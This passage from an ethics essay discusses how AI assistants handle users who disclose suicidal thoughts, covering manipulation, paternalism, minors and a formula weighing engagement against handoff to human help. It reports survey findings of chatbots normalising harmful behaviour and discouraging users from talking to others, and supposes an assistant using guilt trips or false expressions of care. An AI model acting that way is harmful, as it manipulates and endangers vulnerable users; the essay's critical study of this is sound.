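One way to tell fair influence from manipulation is to ask whether the assistant could explain what it was doing without spoiling the effect. It could say, "I hope you'll stay alive, and I'm asking about the dog because he seems to matter to you." But if it were exaggerating the sister's grief to make the person feel guilty, admitting this would undermine the appeal. Users seem to want this kind of openness. Participants in the survey rated the importance of honesty about uncertainty and limits at 4.46 out of 5, respectful pushback at 4.21 and emotional warmth at 3.99.

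### Impaired judgement and paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished a soft form from a hard one. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that aren't fully their own, such as signing a contract while drunk. Hard paternalism overrides choices made freely and with a clear head.

Whiteside's description of a suicidal crisis fits the soft form. The person fixes on ending the pain and struggles to feel hope or remember past resilience. People often don't realise that the urge will probably weaken within days or even hours. If so, an assistant that helps someone remember what they care about helps restore their judgement. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon use the idea of relational autonomy, on which people make their own decisions while being shaped by the people around them. On that view, too, involving the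 sister can support the person's independence.

A person whose judgement about dying is impaired can still be reliable about other things. Someone who won't call a crisis line because the police came last time has a reason many healthy people would accept.

The survey shows how hard it can be to tell impaired judgement from experience. Participants ranked six replies to a user who was thinking about suicide, and the researchers scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff over further engagement, with zero meaning no preference.

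| Participants | Average preference for resources or a handoff |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more signs of high risk | +0.07 |

The participants whom clinicians would most want to hand off to a human cared least about a handoff. Their condition may make them avoid help, or they may know more about what help is like. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, and participants were ranking replies to an imagined disclosure.

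An assistant can be firm about involving another person but flexible about how. A professional in *Beyond the Single Turn* suggested asking whether the user would be more likely to call 988 or use a text line. Making even that small choice may remind them that they can still choose. A user can also choose a contact while they are well, as with ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, so that any later alert follows their own decision.

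The hardest case is a settled wish to die, for example in someone who is terminally ill and has thought about it calmly for years. Soft paternalism doesn't justify overriding that wish. But an assistant reading text can't reliably tell such a wish from a passing crisis, and a mistake could be irreversible. The assistant can keep refusing to help with an attempt and keep offering human contact, while listening without insisting that the person's life is worth living. Some people will find this too deferential, and others too controlling.

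### Children and teenagers

Adults can usually decide for themselves whom to tell about their troubles. Children have less claim to keep suicidal thoughts secret, because their judgement is still developing and other people already have a duty to look after them. Persuasion is also more worrying with children, who may be less able to resist an assistant's view of what makes life valuable.

Common Sense Media's *Claude*, an assessment that used test accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support. (Anthropic restricts Claude to adults.) The assessment says the goal in sensitive mental health conversations should be "rapid handoff to real-world care, not extended engagement". Its reason is that a general-purpose assistant can't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer, because it doesn't know the child as a parent, doctor or counsellor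 would.

Kaveladze and colleagues, who want stricter limits for younger children, worry that a teenager who opens up for the first time and gets a standard referral may take it as a dismissal and not try again. But a quick handoff can be warm. Common Sense Media praised a conversation in which a tester said they couldn't find joy in anything. Claude gave a short reply that combined support with a handoff. It acknowledged the feeling, asked directly about self-harm, and then asked whether the tester had talked to a parent, doctor or counsellor.

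With minors, the disagreement is about how long the assistant should keep talking after it has asked whether the child is in danger and suggested an adult to turn to. The case for keeping the conversation short is strong, unless the child has no safe adult to turn to yet.

### A threshold for engaging

Several of these arguments depend on how much good or harm an assistant does, and a simple formula can relate the quantities involved. Let q be the chance that a user reaches human help under a route-only policy, and r the chance under a combined policy. Let B be the benefit of that help, s the benefit of the assistant's support to a user who doesn't reach it, and h the expected harm of engaging.

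The average value of the route-only policy is qB, and that of the combined policy is rB + (1 − r)s − h. The combined policy is therefore better when

(r − q)B + (1 − r)s > h

The first term is the gain or loss from changing how many users reach human help, and the second is the value of the assistant's support to everyone else.

Two invented cases show how the same values (B is 100 points, s is 10 and h is 5) can lead to opposite results. In the first, the person with the sister works out why calling her feels impossible and texts her instead. In the second, the same person has talked to the assistant every night for a month, and the relief makes it easier to put off telling anyone.

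| | Engagement raises r | Engagement lowers r |
|---|---|---|
| q | 20% | 20% |
| r | 25% | 12% |
| (r − q)B | 5 | −8 |
| (1 − r)s | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| h | 5 | 5 |
| **Net gain from the combined policy** | **7.5** | **−4.2** |

With these values, the combined policy does as much good overall as the route-only policy when r is about 16.7%. At that value, about 17 of every 100 users would reach human help under the combined policy, compared with 20 under the route-only policy.

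For a person who will never accept human help, q and r are both zero and the condition reduces to s > h, which means the assistant only has to do more good than harm on its own.

Greater danger can change the answer. If B rises to 500 and nothing else changes, the combined policy is still the better choice only if it loses fewer than one of the 20 people. This supports Whiteside's advice to push harder for human contact as distress grows. But s may also rise if the conversation helps someone stay alive until morning, and h may rise with it.

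Nobody has measured these quantities for a real assistant, but there is some indirect evidence. Nepal's team found that when chatbots urged outside help, they asked what stood in the way in only 2% of replies, so most aren't yet using an obvious way to raise r. In the survey, participants whose chatbots more often suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis help had no detectable link with contacting a professional. People who already had friends to call may have prompted more suggestions to contact them, so the first finding doesn't prove that such suggestions work.

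The clues about h are more worrying. Just over half of the participants had seen AI normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to others or reinforce an ungrounded belief. The share was 67% among people with active suicidal thoughts and 44% among the rest, although people with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits. A company that estimated h from its average user would probably set it too low for suicidal users.

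### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives equal weight to harm that the assistant causes and harm that it fails to prevent. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse can multiply h by a number greater than one. In the first case, anyone who uses a number above 2.5 would choose the route-only policy over the combined policy.

It also adds up benefits and harms across different people. Five points of average harm could mean slight harm to everyone or a catastrophe for a few. Those few may not be the people who benefit, and they may not have known they were taking a risk.

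Deception can even improve the result. A false "I care about you" might raise s, and a guilt trip might raise r. Montemayor and colleagues would object to the first regardless of its effect, and people who care about autonomy would object to the second. A company using the formula would have to rule out such methods beforehand.

But the formula doesn't count the hurt of being turned away under a route-only policy. Counting it would make the combined policy look better.

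The effect on what people expect from one another is the hardest to include. If millions of people tell an assistant about their suicidal thoughts first, their friends may get less practice at hearing about them and become worse at responding. Each conversation might pass the test on its own and still contribute a little to that change.
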